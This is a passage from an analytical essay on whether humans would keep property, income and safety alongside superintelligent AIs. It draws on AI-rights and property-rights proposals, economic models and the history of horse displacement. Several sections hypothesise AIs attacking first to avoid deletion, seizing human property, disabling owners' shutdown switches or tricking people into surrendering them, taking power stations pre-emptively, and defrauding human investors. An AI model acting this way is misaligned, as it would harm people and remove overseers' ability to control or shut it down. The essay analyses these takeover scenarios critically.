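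The caring AIs could instead pay the others to leave people alone. The price would be slightly more than 5 units in this example, but it could become a tiny part of their wealth once the AIs had expanded beyond Earth. However, paying would give other AIs a reason to threaten people. Even an AI with no use for human land could demand a ransom for leaving it alone, and it could demand more if the caring AIs valued people more. The caring AIs would need to be able to refuse such demands convincingly, or get the other AIs to agree not to make them.

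If the AIs really can make binding agreements, this helps people who have advocates among them. The two caring AIs could make protection for humans a condition of joining the settlement. But giving human lives some weight in a shared set of goals might not protect anyone. Suppose the AIs build a joint successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.9 and human lives a weight of 0.1, and a unit of energy can either make one paperclip or support one life. The successor gets 0.9 from using the unit for a paperclip and 0.1 from using it for a life, so it uses all the energy for paperclips. The caring AIs would do better to insist on goals that guarantee people a minimum, or on a share of the resources, since even a tenth of the energy would support many people.

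If the settlement wasn't truly binding, caring AIs would also have to stay strong enough to enforce its terms, which would be difficult if generous AIs grew more slowly than the rest, as in Mohseni's model. Indifferent AIs might sometimes help defend people, for example if the weaker ones feared they would be next to lose their property. Without such help, moving to a caring AI's territory, the most hopeful version of Thompson's exit option, would protect people only as long as that AI could hold it.

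## Whether stronger AIs would respect human property

People without an AI to defend them might still be safe if every AI had its own reasons to uphold laws protecting human property. Some supporters argue that AIs with legal rights would earn more by trading with people than by attacking them. Others think AIs would leave human property alone even if people had nothing to trade, because seizing it would make the AIs' own property less secure.

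### How legal rights could make peace pay

The argument from trade comes from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026). They propose that AIs with roughly human ability or greater should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations already can.

Today an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company gains by deleting or retraining it, and the police would side with the company if the AI resisted. An AI that understands this has a reason to strike first, and people who understand the AI's position have the same reason. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

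| What happens | Without rights (AI, humans) | With contract rights (AI, humans) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3,000, 3,000 | more than 5,000 each |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Without rights, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an aggressor brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

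Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A ban on deleting AIs would help only a little. In one version of the model, the ban raises the payoff of an AI that obeys its owner to 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But the AI would still fight if it expected to gain more than 1,500. People would also be tempted to repeal the ban, since it benefits AIs at people's expense.

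Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce that contract, but a contract never to destroy each other would be worthless because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001 units, more than a successful attack would have brought.

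Each side now does best by matching what the other does, whether that is peace or attack, so keeping the peace requires each to trust the other. If peace is worth 5,100 units, the AI should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 9 percent. If peace is worth 6,000, that threshold rises to 50 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights would help build trust by showing AIs that people meant to trade.

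The model doesn't discount future payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if the AI values a unit in the next round at only 0.999 of a unit now, even an endless series of exchanges is worth just 3,000 units, less than the 5,000 prize for attacking, so it should attack. For trade to be worth more than attacking, the discount factor must be above 0.9994. That is easy to meet if the two sides trade every day, since the AI can then value a unit a year away at only about 80 percent of a unit today, but very hard to meet if they trade once a year. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, however rich people become through trade.

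Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies support the general mechanism, but in both cases the two sides had something to offer each other.

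### When people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer. An AI might prefer buying land or energy to fighting over it, but only until it has bought what it wants. After that, the proposal depends on human labour being worth paying for. They think comparative advantage could keep that labour valuable for a long time, for much the same reasons as Smith and with the same exception for AIs that are short of energy. They write that "We are dead either way", with or without AI rights, if AIs are so powerful that they neither need people nor fear them.

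Legal rights could help AIs become strong enough to take human property, because an AI could save its earnings and spend them on chips or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI without rights would attack at once, so rights would at worst postpone the conflict. But they acknowledge that people would be less likely to win a later one. They would therefore let an AI keep its rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous, and would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely. These limits would work only while people could enforce them.

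### The fear of being next

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, also thinks AIs should own property but doesn't assume that they would ever buy human labour. People could live on income from their property while AIs did all the work. Assadi argues that the AIs would still have a reason not to rob people, because each AI would wonder whether its own property might be taken next. Even an AI whose property was safe would then find less to buy, since others would work and invest less if they feared losing what they made.

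Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where everything not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that taking Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property everywhere else.

Seizing Alaska could plausibly leave the other American states poorer. American households own more than $150 trillion, so taking Alaska would add less than 1 percent to what the rest of the country has. The seizure would be a net loss if it made everyone's property even 1 percent less valuable.

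The same calculation applies to AIs. If humans own a fraction *h* of the world's wealth, the AIs own 1 − *h*. If the AIs seize the humans' share and destroy a fraction *d* of the total in the process, they end up with 1 − *d*, so they gain whenever *d* is less than *h*. The fear of economic damage therefore protects people least at the start, when they own the most. If humans own 60 percent of the world's wealth, a seizure would have to destroy more than 60 percent of it to leave the AIs worse off, whereas a loss of slightly more than 1 percent is enough if humans own 1 percent.

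#### War communism

Assadi's main evidence that seizures can do enormous damage is war communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and tried to eliminate private trade. Lenin expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within half a year. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said that industrial output instead fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people, and Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years.

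War communism can't explain the whole collapse, because Russia had just been through the First World War and was fighting a civil war. A more important difference from the AI case is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, and a peasant who expects to lose the next harvest has little reason to plant more than the family needs. If AIs took property only from people who produced nothing, no producer would lose anything directly, and the economy would suffer only if the AIs that did the work expected the seizures to spread to them. War communism shows how much damage that expectation can do, but not whether AIs would have it.

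#### Why a working AI might worry about rentiers

Assadi thinks stronger AIs would respect human property because AIs that work today may later have to live off what they own. Newer models will eventually make the weakest working AIs obsolete, leaving them in the same position as humans, with savings but no work to sell. If they had earlier helped to establish that owners who are no longer useful can lose everything, that precedent could be used to take their own property.

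Some AIs might be confident of never becoming obsolete, but they would still employ and trade with AIs that lacked that confidence. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might stop working or demand higher pay to make up for the risk of being robbed later.

AIs could respect human property without inheriting a human feeling for it. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers often expect a successful hunter to share the kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. Large societies came to respect private fortunes because this helped them coordinate, not because people are born with the idea. Similarly, an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it might expect to get more of them that way than through a risky revolt.

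#### Hanson's case for shared law

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He wrote that people choosing a country to retire to care less about whether the residents share their values than about low prices and safety from theft. He argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people should likewise care mostly about whether robots respect their property. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

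*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* added that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could presumably give them other good values too. Assadi's version avoids the commenter's objection because the AIs obey the law out of self-interest. But it still depends on Hanson's condition that the same law covers robots and people. If AIs had a separate way of keeping the peace among themselves, they could ignore human property without putting their own at risk.

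### Where AIs might draw the line

Filan's objections on AXRP are mostly about whether AIs could rob humans under a rule that reassured everyone else. One such rule would let AIs take property only from those who do nothing useful. Working AIs would be safe while they worked, and they could upgrade themselves to avoid becoming obsolete. Engineers can record how an AI was trained, inspect its insides and design it to be easy to improve, whereas nobody designed the human brain for upgrades.

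Assadi replies that people might be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. But people who had to become useful again to be safe would no longer be rentiers. Filan also suggests that progress might eventually end, which would leave a final generation of AIs with no successors to fear. Assadi answers that changing fashions could make even a perfectly efficient AI obsolete, though he calls this very speculative.

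An obsolete AI might also differ from a human retiree in not needing to keep its property. An AI that wants paperclips could give everything it owns to a newer AI with the same goal and lose nothing it cares about. A rule against useless owners would threaten its goal only if it couldn't find or build such a successor.

The strongest AIs might also be able to ignore the weaker ones' fears. Filan points out that the strongest could kill the weaker AIs and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first. Small models might also remain the cheapest way to do simple jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to replace the ones they killed.

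#### A rule that protects only AIs

The AIs could instead protect only the property of AIs. Assadi doubts they would divide the world this way, because most possible divisions never lead to war. Coalitions might include both humans and AIs, or might pit some AIs against others. Assadi thinks the division between AIs and humans would matter most if people denied AIs all rights and gave them a common grievance, as with slaves who revolt.

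But a seizure should frighten other owners less when a clear line separates their property from what was seized. In 1865, the United States freed its remaining slaves without compensating their owners. This abolished an enormous amount of what the law had treated as property, but other kinds of property stayed secure. On AXRP, Assadi compares the end of human ownership of AIs to the end of slavery and expects people to keep their land and companies. If AIs can gain their freedom without making all other property less secure, humans might also lose their property without making the AIs' property less secure.

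*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, another of Hanson's posts, accepts that everyone else could always agree to rob a small group, such as retirees. Hanson's remedy, proposed for digital copies of human minds, is to integrate the newcomers as fully as possible with everyone else. If AIs and people worked for the same companies and borrowed from the same banks, robbing people would also hurt many AIs that had lent to them or owned businesses with them. This would help most while people were still active in the economy, because a retired owner who only collects dividends has fewer such ties.

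#### Agreements that people cannot join

Filan also suggests that AIs might coordinate in ways people can't, for example by running accurate simulations of each other before making a deal. They could then treat people the way people treat animals that don't understand trade. Assadi replies that people would need to understand only the basic rules. Amazon doesn't steal from someone selling ice cream on a beach, even though the seller may know nothing about Amazon's corporate structure or software.

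The example shows that property can be secure despite a large gap in sophistication, but Amazon is subject to courts and police that it doesn't control. Superintelligences might not be subject to anything similar. Assadi puts more weight on Amazon and the ice cream seller having developed within the same legal system. In his view, the worst historical seizures, such as those in Tasmania, mostly involved groups with no law in common, whereas AIs would acquire their property under human law.

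Assadi concedes that AIs with no coordination problems would have no use for property rights, but he expects some problems to remain. For example, if two AIs built a machine together to enforce a treaty, one of them could hide a flaw in it.

Imperfect coordination is also dangerous, because a single AI could start a chain of seizures. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans, and that once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one robs humans is about 63 percent. Assadi agrees that this is concerning and suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system. He notes that the United States failed to police the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

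The argument also assumes that no single AI pulls far ahead of the others, since an AI that needed nobody else's work wouldn't care about the others' confidence. Assadi puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. He also estimates the chance of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are informal guesses, but they show that even Assadi doesn't think his proposal would make people safe.

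#### Would anyone build AIs that own themselves?

A company has little reason to spend heavily on training an AI that can keep its own wages. Assadi sees this as an advantage, because companies would build such AIs only if they could train them to hand over some of their earnings willingly. Each company would then profit from solving its own alignment problem, whereas it would bear only part of the damage from a revolt, which would harm everyone.

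Filan objects that a company able to make an AI give away its money could probably make it do anything else, so people wouldn't need property rights to protect them. Assadi replies that values may drift over many generations of AIs, so property rights would be a backup if alignment weakened. Assadi would also accept a compromise in which a company kept a fixed share of what its AI earned.

### Losing property without theft

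The fear of being next to lose property is strongest when AIs take everything at once, and much weaker when people lose their property slowly and legally. Assadi expects AIs to own most of the world's property eventually even if they never steal, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings.

Suppose a family has $1 million in an economy where total wealth doubles every five years. A plot of land costs $100,000 today, and land prices rise in line with total wealth. After 50 years, the world is 1,024 times as rich, and the plot costs $102.4 million.

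| What the family does for 50 years | Its fortune | Its share of world wealth, compared with today | Plots it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 million | 100 percent | 10 |
| Spends all its returns | $1 million | 0.1 percent | 0.01 |
| Earns 7 percent a year and spends nothing | $29 million | 3 percent | 0.3 |
| Earns as much as the economy grows but spends 4 percent of its fortune a year | $174 million | 17 percent | 1.7 |
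| Earns as much as the economy grows and spends nothing | $1,024 million | 100 percent | 10 |

The family that spends 4 percent a year could live extremely well if most goods became cheap. But its share of wealth would still shrink if AIs saved everything, and it could buy less than a fifth as much land as before. Only a family that spent nothing would keep its share.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson describes the fear that richer rivals will outbid one's descendants for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. The problem is worst when the rivals want the same things. Hanson thinks that modest savings and secure property rights could still keep many descendants alive. This is likely if the savings grow with the economy, but much less so if they don't. If $1,000 of a family's yearly food bill pays for land and energy, and the prices of both rise about a thousandfold over 50 years,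 that part of the bill reaches about $1 million. A fixed fortune would last only if farming used far less land and energy per meal.

A family that already owns its plot can't be outbid for it, but may not be able to afford to stay. An annual tax of 1 percent of the land's value would be slightly more than $1 million, which would use up the fixed fortune in a year. The same rate could apply to everyone, including AIs, so the tax would give AIs no reason to fear that the law no longer protected owners.

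#### Bad investments, bad deals and new shares

Human investors may struggle to earn returns that match economic growth. An index fund invests in many established companies, but in a technological revolution much of the growth comes from new ones. AIs might start firms that never sell shares to the public, or that grow so fast from their own profits that they don't need outside investors. People who owned all the companies of 2026 could then own very little of the economy 50 years later.

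People might not get all the gains from their capital, even if they controlled it completely. To capture everything an AI firm earned from a loan, a human lender would have to know how much the loan was worth to the firm. A lender who charged less than that would leave the difference with the AI, which could invest it. Over many loans, AIs would build up their own capital and need human lenders less.

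People may also accept bad deals. A superintelligence could be extremely persuasive, and its contracts could be too complex for a human to understand. Courts can cancel fraudulent contracts, but only if a judge can recognise the fraud.

Shareholders can lose out when a company dilutes their stakes by issuing new shares. If people own 60 of a company's 100 shares and its AI managers issue 900 more to themselves, the people keep their 60 shares, but their stake falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. Existing law limits this by requiring directors to serve shareholders' interests, but the managers could say the new shares were fair payment for a valuable invention, and a human court might have no way to check.

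Aligned AIs could help with all of these problems by investing for people and reading their contracts. If such AIs were as capable as any others, people might keep most of their capital. But property was supposed to protect people even if AIs weren't aligned, and an adviser with its own goals could also lose them money.

Some people wouldn't regard a smaller human share as a loss. The family with $174 million is far richer than before, and Barnett and his colleagues expect a similar future for most people. Such gains would address worries about living standards, provided land and energy stay affordable, but would do little to address worries about influence, which depends more on how much people own relative to others.

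### Governments that no longer need citizens

Taxes and company law depend on governments, and governments have so far depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run on AI labour with a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work, and so has less reason to respond to what they want. In an AI-powered state, AIs would also carry out most of the laws, and their decisions might be too complex for people to review without the help of more AIs.

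*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument and recommends taxing AI use now, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. As evidence, it claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about those two countries, whose governments have spent heavily on subsidies and public jobs. They are better evidence that a state can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say in government. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built early can last.

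*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If the resulting disruption damaged the investment or political support that AI development needs, progress could stall before people became unnecessary.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that it may be too fatalistic to expect democracy and state support to end once citizens' work has lost most of its value. Every developed country already supports many people whose work it doesn't value highly, including disabled and elderly people, and this support need not end. The elderly are a weak comparison, though, because nearly all workers have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves. AIs don't have these reasons to support pensions for humans.

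### Spreading ownership more widely

Many people own almost nothing, so secure property rights alone would do little for them. Trammell and Ho compare ways to share the income from capital after AGI and rank them by how much control they give people over the capital itself.

Among the main proposals, a universal basic income gives people the least control, because the government pays everyone cash and people can protect the payments only through politics. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote as a shareholder, even if a company moves abroad. Alaska pays residents a dividend from such a fund. With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves, so their dividends don't depend on the state continuing to pay them.

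Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might provide shares directly instead of a basic income that people could use to buy them. Some people would save too little, perhaps because they were used to living on wages. Wide ownership could also protect people from a few very rich owners who might use their machines to dominate everyone else. A large fund may also be able to buy into private companies that turn small investors away.

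Universal basic capital would also face the problems in the family's example. Its owners' portion of the world's wealth would shrink if they spent more of their returns than other owners did. A ban on selling the shares would stop people from losing them through fraud or bad luck, but it could leave people holding stock in companies that new ones were overtaking. A share is only a claim that courts enforce, so it is worth little if the company's AIs no longer obey the courts.

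Trammell and Ho therefore also consider giving people devices that could shut down or destroy the machines they own. They offer this mainly as an extreme illustration and acknowledge that it would carry immense risks. Owners could then withhold their capital, as striking workers withhold their labour. This would give people leverage because the threat wouldn't depend on a court. But it would also give AIs a strong reason to disable the switches or trick people into handing them over, and an AI that built new machines without switches would gradually escape the threat.

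## The record of horses and other animals

Nobody has seen people live among superintelligences, but machines have already taken the work of one large population, horses. In the twentieth century the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines could replace human workers as they had replaced horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the warning looked sound in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent. Unemployment has mostly stayed far below that since, and most economists now dismiss the comparison. But people also predicted several times that machines would replace horses before it happened.

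### Seventy years of new work

Steam trains quickly replaced horses in some jobs. There were 29 coaches a day between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and one by 1833. But trains couldn't reach a shop or a farmhouse, so more rail freight meant more carting by horse at either end of the line. Between 1851 and 1901, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled.

Farm machinery had a similar effect. Evans (1951), in *Horses on Farms Today*, reports that the number of farm horses in England and Wales rose by about 110,000 between 1881 and 1910, even though farmers were ploughing less land. One reason was that the new mowers and harvesting machines needed horses to pull them. For about 70 years after the first railways, then, horses mostly complemented machines, much like the workers in Korinek and Suh's model who still do the tasks that machines can't.

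The internal combustion engine could also do the short trips and odd jobs. Horses pulled 77 percent of the vehicles entering the City of London in 1911 and less than 1 percent by about 1950. Farms changed more slowly. Early tractors were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, and most had no rubber tyres for hauling until the 1930s. In 1940, 53 percent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and about 5 percent had a tractor and no animals. Engineers then removed the remaining obstacles to replacing farm animals one by one.

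### How many horses there were

The most widely quoted figures come from the economic historian Gregory Clark. *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark, 2006) reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to fewer than two million by 1924. The passage, reprinted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, lists ploughing, short-distance haulage, canal boats, mines and armies among the work horses still did.

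Farms can account for less than half of Clark's total. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* gives about 1.5 million horses for the whole of Great Britain in 1901, 1.1 million of them doing farm work. The remaining 1.7 million in Clark's total would have to have been in towns, mines, barracks and private stables. Austen's *Changes through the ages* (2024) also gives a late Victorian total of more than three million horses, but counts only "at least one million" as working animals. Clark's figure may therefore be closer to the number of all horses than to the number of working horses.

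American records are better. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) dates the peak in the number of horses on farms to 1918 and also gives figures for horses kept elsewhere. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives yearly counts from 1940.

| Animals counted | Early count | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| Horses in England (Clark) | 3.25 million in 1901 | under 2 million in 1924 |
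| Horses in Great Britain's farm census (Vision of Britain) | 1.51 million in 1901 | 0.93 million in 1931 |
| Working farm horses in England and Wales (Evans) | nearly 1 million in 1910 | 549,000 in 1939, 289,000 in 1950 |
| Horses and mules on US farms (Olmstead and Rhode, Csorba) | 26.7 million in 1918 | 14.5 million in 1940, under 3 million in 1960 |
| Horses off US farms (Olmstead and Rhode) | 3.45 million in 1910 | 380,000 in 1925 |

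The number of horses and mules on American farms fell at an increasing rate. It dropped 44 percent in the two decades to 1940, 46 percent in the next decade and 57 percent in the eight years after that. By the 1954 farm census, which Southeast AgNet (2026) cites, tractors outnumbered horses and mules by about 4.7 million to 4.1 million.

Tractors contributed little to the early decline in British horse numbers. England and Wales had fewer than 20,000 tractors in 1930. Evans attributes the fall in horse numbers on farms before the late 1930s mainly to motor transport and to farmers ploughing less land.

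### Why cheaper feed didn't save them

Clark argues that there was always a wage, meaning the value of a horse's work to its owner, at which every horse could have stayed in work. But that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed, let alone for breeding a replacement.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example of how this fits with comparative advantage. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or do 5 ton-miles of haulage (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles for the horse and 10 for the tractor, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns both can have the horse plough an acre in place of the tractor and use the tractor for 10 more ton-miles of haulage.

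Suppose haulage earns 10 cents per ton-mile and the horse costs 80 cents a day to keep. If the horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, it brings in an extra dollar and is worth keeping. If competition from other tractors pushes the rate down to 6 cents, the horse brings in only 60 cents, and the farmer is better off without it, even though its comparative advantage has not changed.

Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. One commenter on the essay asked why this didn't keep horses in work. Part of the answer is that horses also had to be looked after. On the English farms Evans surveyed from 1948 to 1950, feed and grazing made up about two thirds of a horse's yearly cost, and most of the rest was labour. With those proportions, halving the price of feed reduces the total cost by only about a third.

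Another commenter pointed out that cattle and sheep would eat the hay that horses no longer needed, so the price of feed could never fall much below the level set by the land's next best use. The same would apply to human food if AIs had other uses for farmland and energy, which is one way wages could end up below subsistence.

Horses also became harder to use as the services and equipment they depended on became scarce. Evans found that village blacksmiths were retiring without successors, so some farmers gave up horses because they couldn't get them shod. In the wet spring of 1951, many farmers would have been glad to sow with horses but no longer had horse-drawn seed drills. People could likewise become less productive without losing any ability. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that a job consisting mainly of talking to colleagues gets harder for a human when 99 percent of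 them are AIs.

Horses lost value even in places that had hardly any tractors. In 1925, only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor, but the price of horses there had halved since 1920, partly because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their horses. Cheap horses then delayed the arrival of tractors. Similarly, a worker whose employer never buys an AI could face a pay cut because AIs have displaced people elsewhere.

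### What became of the animals

The horse population shrank mainly because people stopped breeding horses. When the price of a grown horse falls below the cost of raising a colt, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio of this price to this cost reduced the number of colts relative to all horses by about 7 to 9 percent.

By about 1930, American breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep numbers steady. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Animals still provided 60 percent of the pulling power on farms in 1930, but since the mid-1920s they had usually made up less than a third of the new power farmers added. Breeders noticed the change years before it was clear from the number of working horses.

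Slaughter came later. Csorba calculates that the number of horses and mules killed in federally inspected plants was 6 percent of the number that disappeared from farms in 1940, and about 40 percent from 1948 to 1958. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba uses "disappeared" to mean the yearly fall in the population. Foals replaced some of the animals that died, so total deaths were higher than that fall, and the share killed in these plants was lower than the percentages above. The figures also leave out slaughter elsewhere.

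Olmstead and Rhode think affection helps explain why farmers sent so few horses to slaughter at first. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. The six horses on three of the farms in Evans's survey worked an average of only 77 hours each in 1949–50. They cost about £15 a year each, and farmers often kept such horses in case a tractor broke down. Affection and low costs helped many horses live out their lives on farms with little work, but did little to keep up the number of foals.

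Horse numbers in the United States later partly recovered because people liked riding. A 1999 survey found 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all of them for recreation. More than 3.2 million of these were on farms, up from fewer than 3 million in 1960. The 1999 total was still only a fifth of the number on farms alone in 1918. Britain now has well under a million horses, according to Austen.

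This recovery is some evidence that a stronger party can keep wanting a weaker one's company. It is more relevant than the experiments with human shoppers to the hope that AIs might pay for human performers, because here the stronger party is the customer. But riders wanted far fewer horses than farmers had, and they chose which ones to breed.

Horses also still do ordinary farm work among the Amish, whose religious communities restrict machinery. One commenter jokingly compared the Amish, from a horse's point of view, to an aligned superintelligence. Amish society resembles the one in Korinek and Suh's model that reserves some jobs for people, except that the horses had no part in making the rule.

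### What people have that horses lacked

A horse was property, more like a machine than an employee, and its owner kept whatever it earned. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that a horse couldn't opt out. People can own things, sign contracts, vote, resist together and decide whether to have children. Only some of these abilities would help someone whose work had lost its value, and only some depend on law.

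| Ability | If human work loses its value | If the law stops protecting people |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting or striking | little help, since nobody needs the work | little help, and others may force them to work |
| Owning property | can replace wages | covers only what they can defend |
| Making contracts, such as for a pension | helps those who made them in time | no help |
| Voting | can secure public support | no help |
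| Deciding whether to have children | prevents a decline like the horse's, if parents can feed them | lasts until someone uses force |
| Resisting together | helps if they can still do damage | helps if they can still do damage |

Property would have made the largest difference to horses. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so a horse that owned three acres could have lived on them without working, or rented them to a cattle farmer. In 1915, American horses and mules lived off about 93 million acres, more than a quarter of the harvested cropland, plus a lot of pasture. (The historian David Edgerton, in an extract posted as *David Edgerton* (2008), gives the more familiar figure of a third of all agricultural land.) By 1960, they needed only 5 million acres of cropland.

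People who own land or shares would start in that better position. But a deed, a pension or a vote is useful only if others respect it. Whether AIs would do so depends on whether arguments such as Assadi's hold. Assadi argues that robbing people would make every owner less secure.

Control over having children also protects people. Horses became scarce because breeders stopped wanting them, whereas parents don't need an employer's permission to have a child. But when breeders cut back, fewer horses competed for the remaining work, which supported the price of those still alive. The number of human workers would adjust much more slowly, so wages could fall further.

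Of the protections in the table, only resistance could still work if human labor lost its value and the law no longer protected people. On AXRP, Assadi noted that insurgents often inflict serious losses on much stronger opponents. Filan added that people could do more damage if the AIs had more valuable possessions, though the AIs might also be much better at guarding them.

A stronger party can also weaken resistance in advance. Stallions are hard to handle, so American farmers castrated nearly all their male horses before they were grown. In 1920, there were more than eight million geldings and only 129,000 stallions. AIs that expected human resistance might likewise act before it began, for example by taking over the power stations or weapons that people could use against them.

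The comparison with horses is therefore good evidence that a population can lose its economic value after decades of growing demand for its work, but much weaker evidence about what happens to people who own property and can organise. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, are more pessimistic. They take Clark's passage to suggest that AIs might replace humans with better trading partners.

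### Ants and the problem of communication

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. They usually mean that we could take anything we want from ants. Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, argues that this is wrong because ants could do a lot of useful work that we couldn't force them to do, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, mending small cracks or looking for smoke inside a wall.

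Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants might therefore sweep the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. On these rough numbers, ants could plausibly earn more than their food costs.

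Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. If ants could understand even a very simple offer, such as honey in the garden if they leave the kitchen, both sides would benefit, and we wouldn't have to kill them. AIs will be able to make people offers like that, so the usual comparison with ants leaves out an important advantage that people have.

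This advantage doesn't make people useful, as Grace acknowledges. Ants can do things that humans can't, but AIs may eventually do everything that humans can. Grace even wonders whether AIs might trade with ants for longer than with people, since they could probably learn to talk to ants. Grace still expects people to keep many niche uses for a while, and notes that someone with no useful skills can at least agree to move out of the way.

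A homeowner might pay ants only a little to move out of the way. If an exterminator charges $200, the homeowner has no selfish reason to give the ants more than $200 worth of honey, and would give them less if they became easier to kill.

Another reply to Grace is that AIs may coordinate with each other in ways that humans can't, such as by reading each other's code, just as humans use contracts that ants can't. A person could understand an AI's offer but be unable to tell whether the AI would keep its word, or to prove that they would keep their own as another AI could. Grace suspects that ants have a similar weakness, since an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago.

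Grace responds to a related worry by saying that people can trade productively with a smarter party without having all of its concepts. That is convincing for simple exchanges in which both sides hand something over at once, but less so for the decades-long promises that people who could no longer work would depend on.

### Livestock

Some animals have become very numerous without being able to make agreements. There are about 1.5 billion cattle in the world and more than 20 billion chickens. When tractors replaced horses on American farms, roughly 80 million acres of pasture were no longer needed to feed them, and farmers used most of that land for dairy cows and beef cattle because they were more profitable.

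Some ant species also keep livestock, protecting aphids from predators and carrying them to new feeding places in return for the sugary liquid they produce. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus for food, and stop collecting any kind of leaf that harms it. The fungi that some of these ants farm no longer produce spores, so they have lost a means of spreading without the ants. The partnership has kept these fungi alive for millions of years, but it has also left them much less able to live on their own.

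Domestic animals have changed to suit their owners in similar ways. Before tractors, breeders made farm horses heavier and stronger because farmers wanted more pulling power. A modern chicken raised for meat grows so fast that farmers usually kill it at about six weeks, although chickens can live for years. Its owner protects it from foxes and disease for the same reason Olson's ruler protects taxpayers, and also decides how long it lives.

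Livestock therefore show that a stronger party may keep a weaker one fed and defended for thousands of years and still leave it with a life few people would accept. Even this arrangement lasts only while the animals are the best way to get what their owner wants. If companies could make the same meat and milk more cheaply without animals, farmers would have the same reason to stop breeding cattle as they once had with horses.

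## Peoples and states that faced stronger powers

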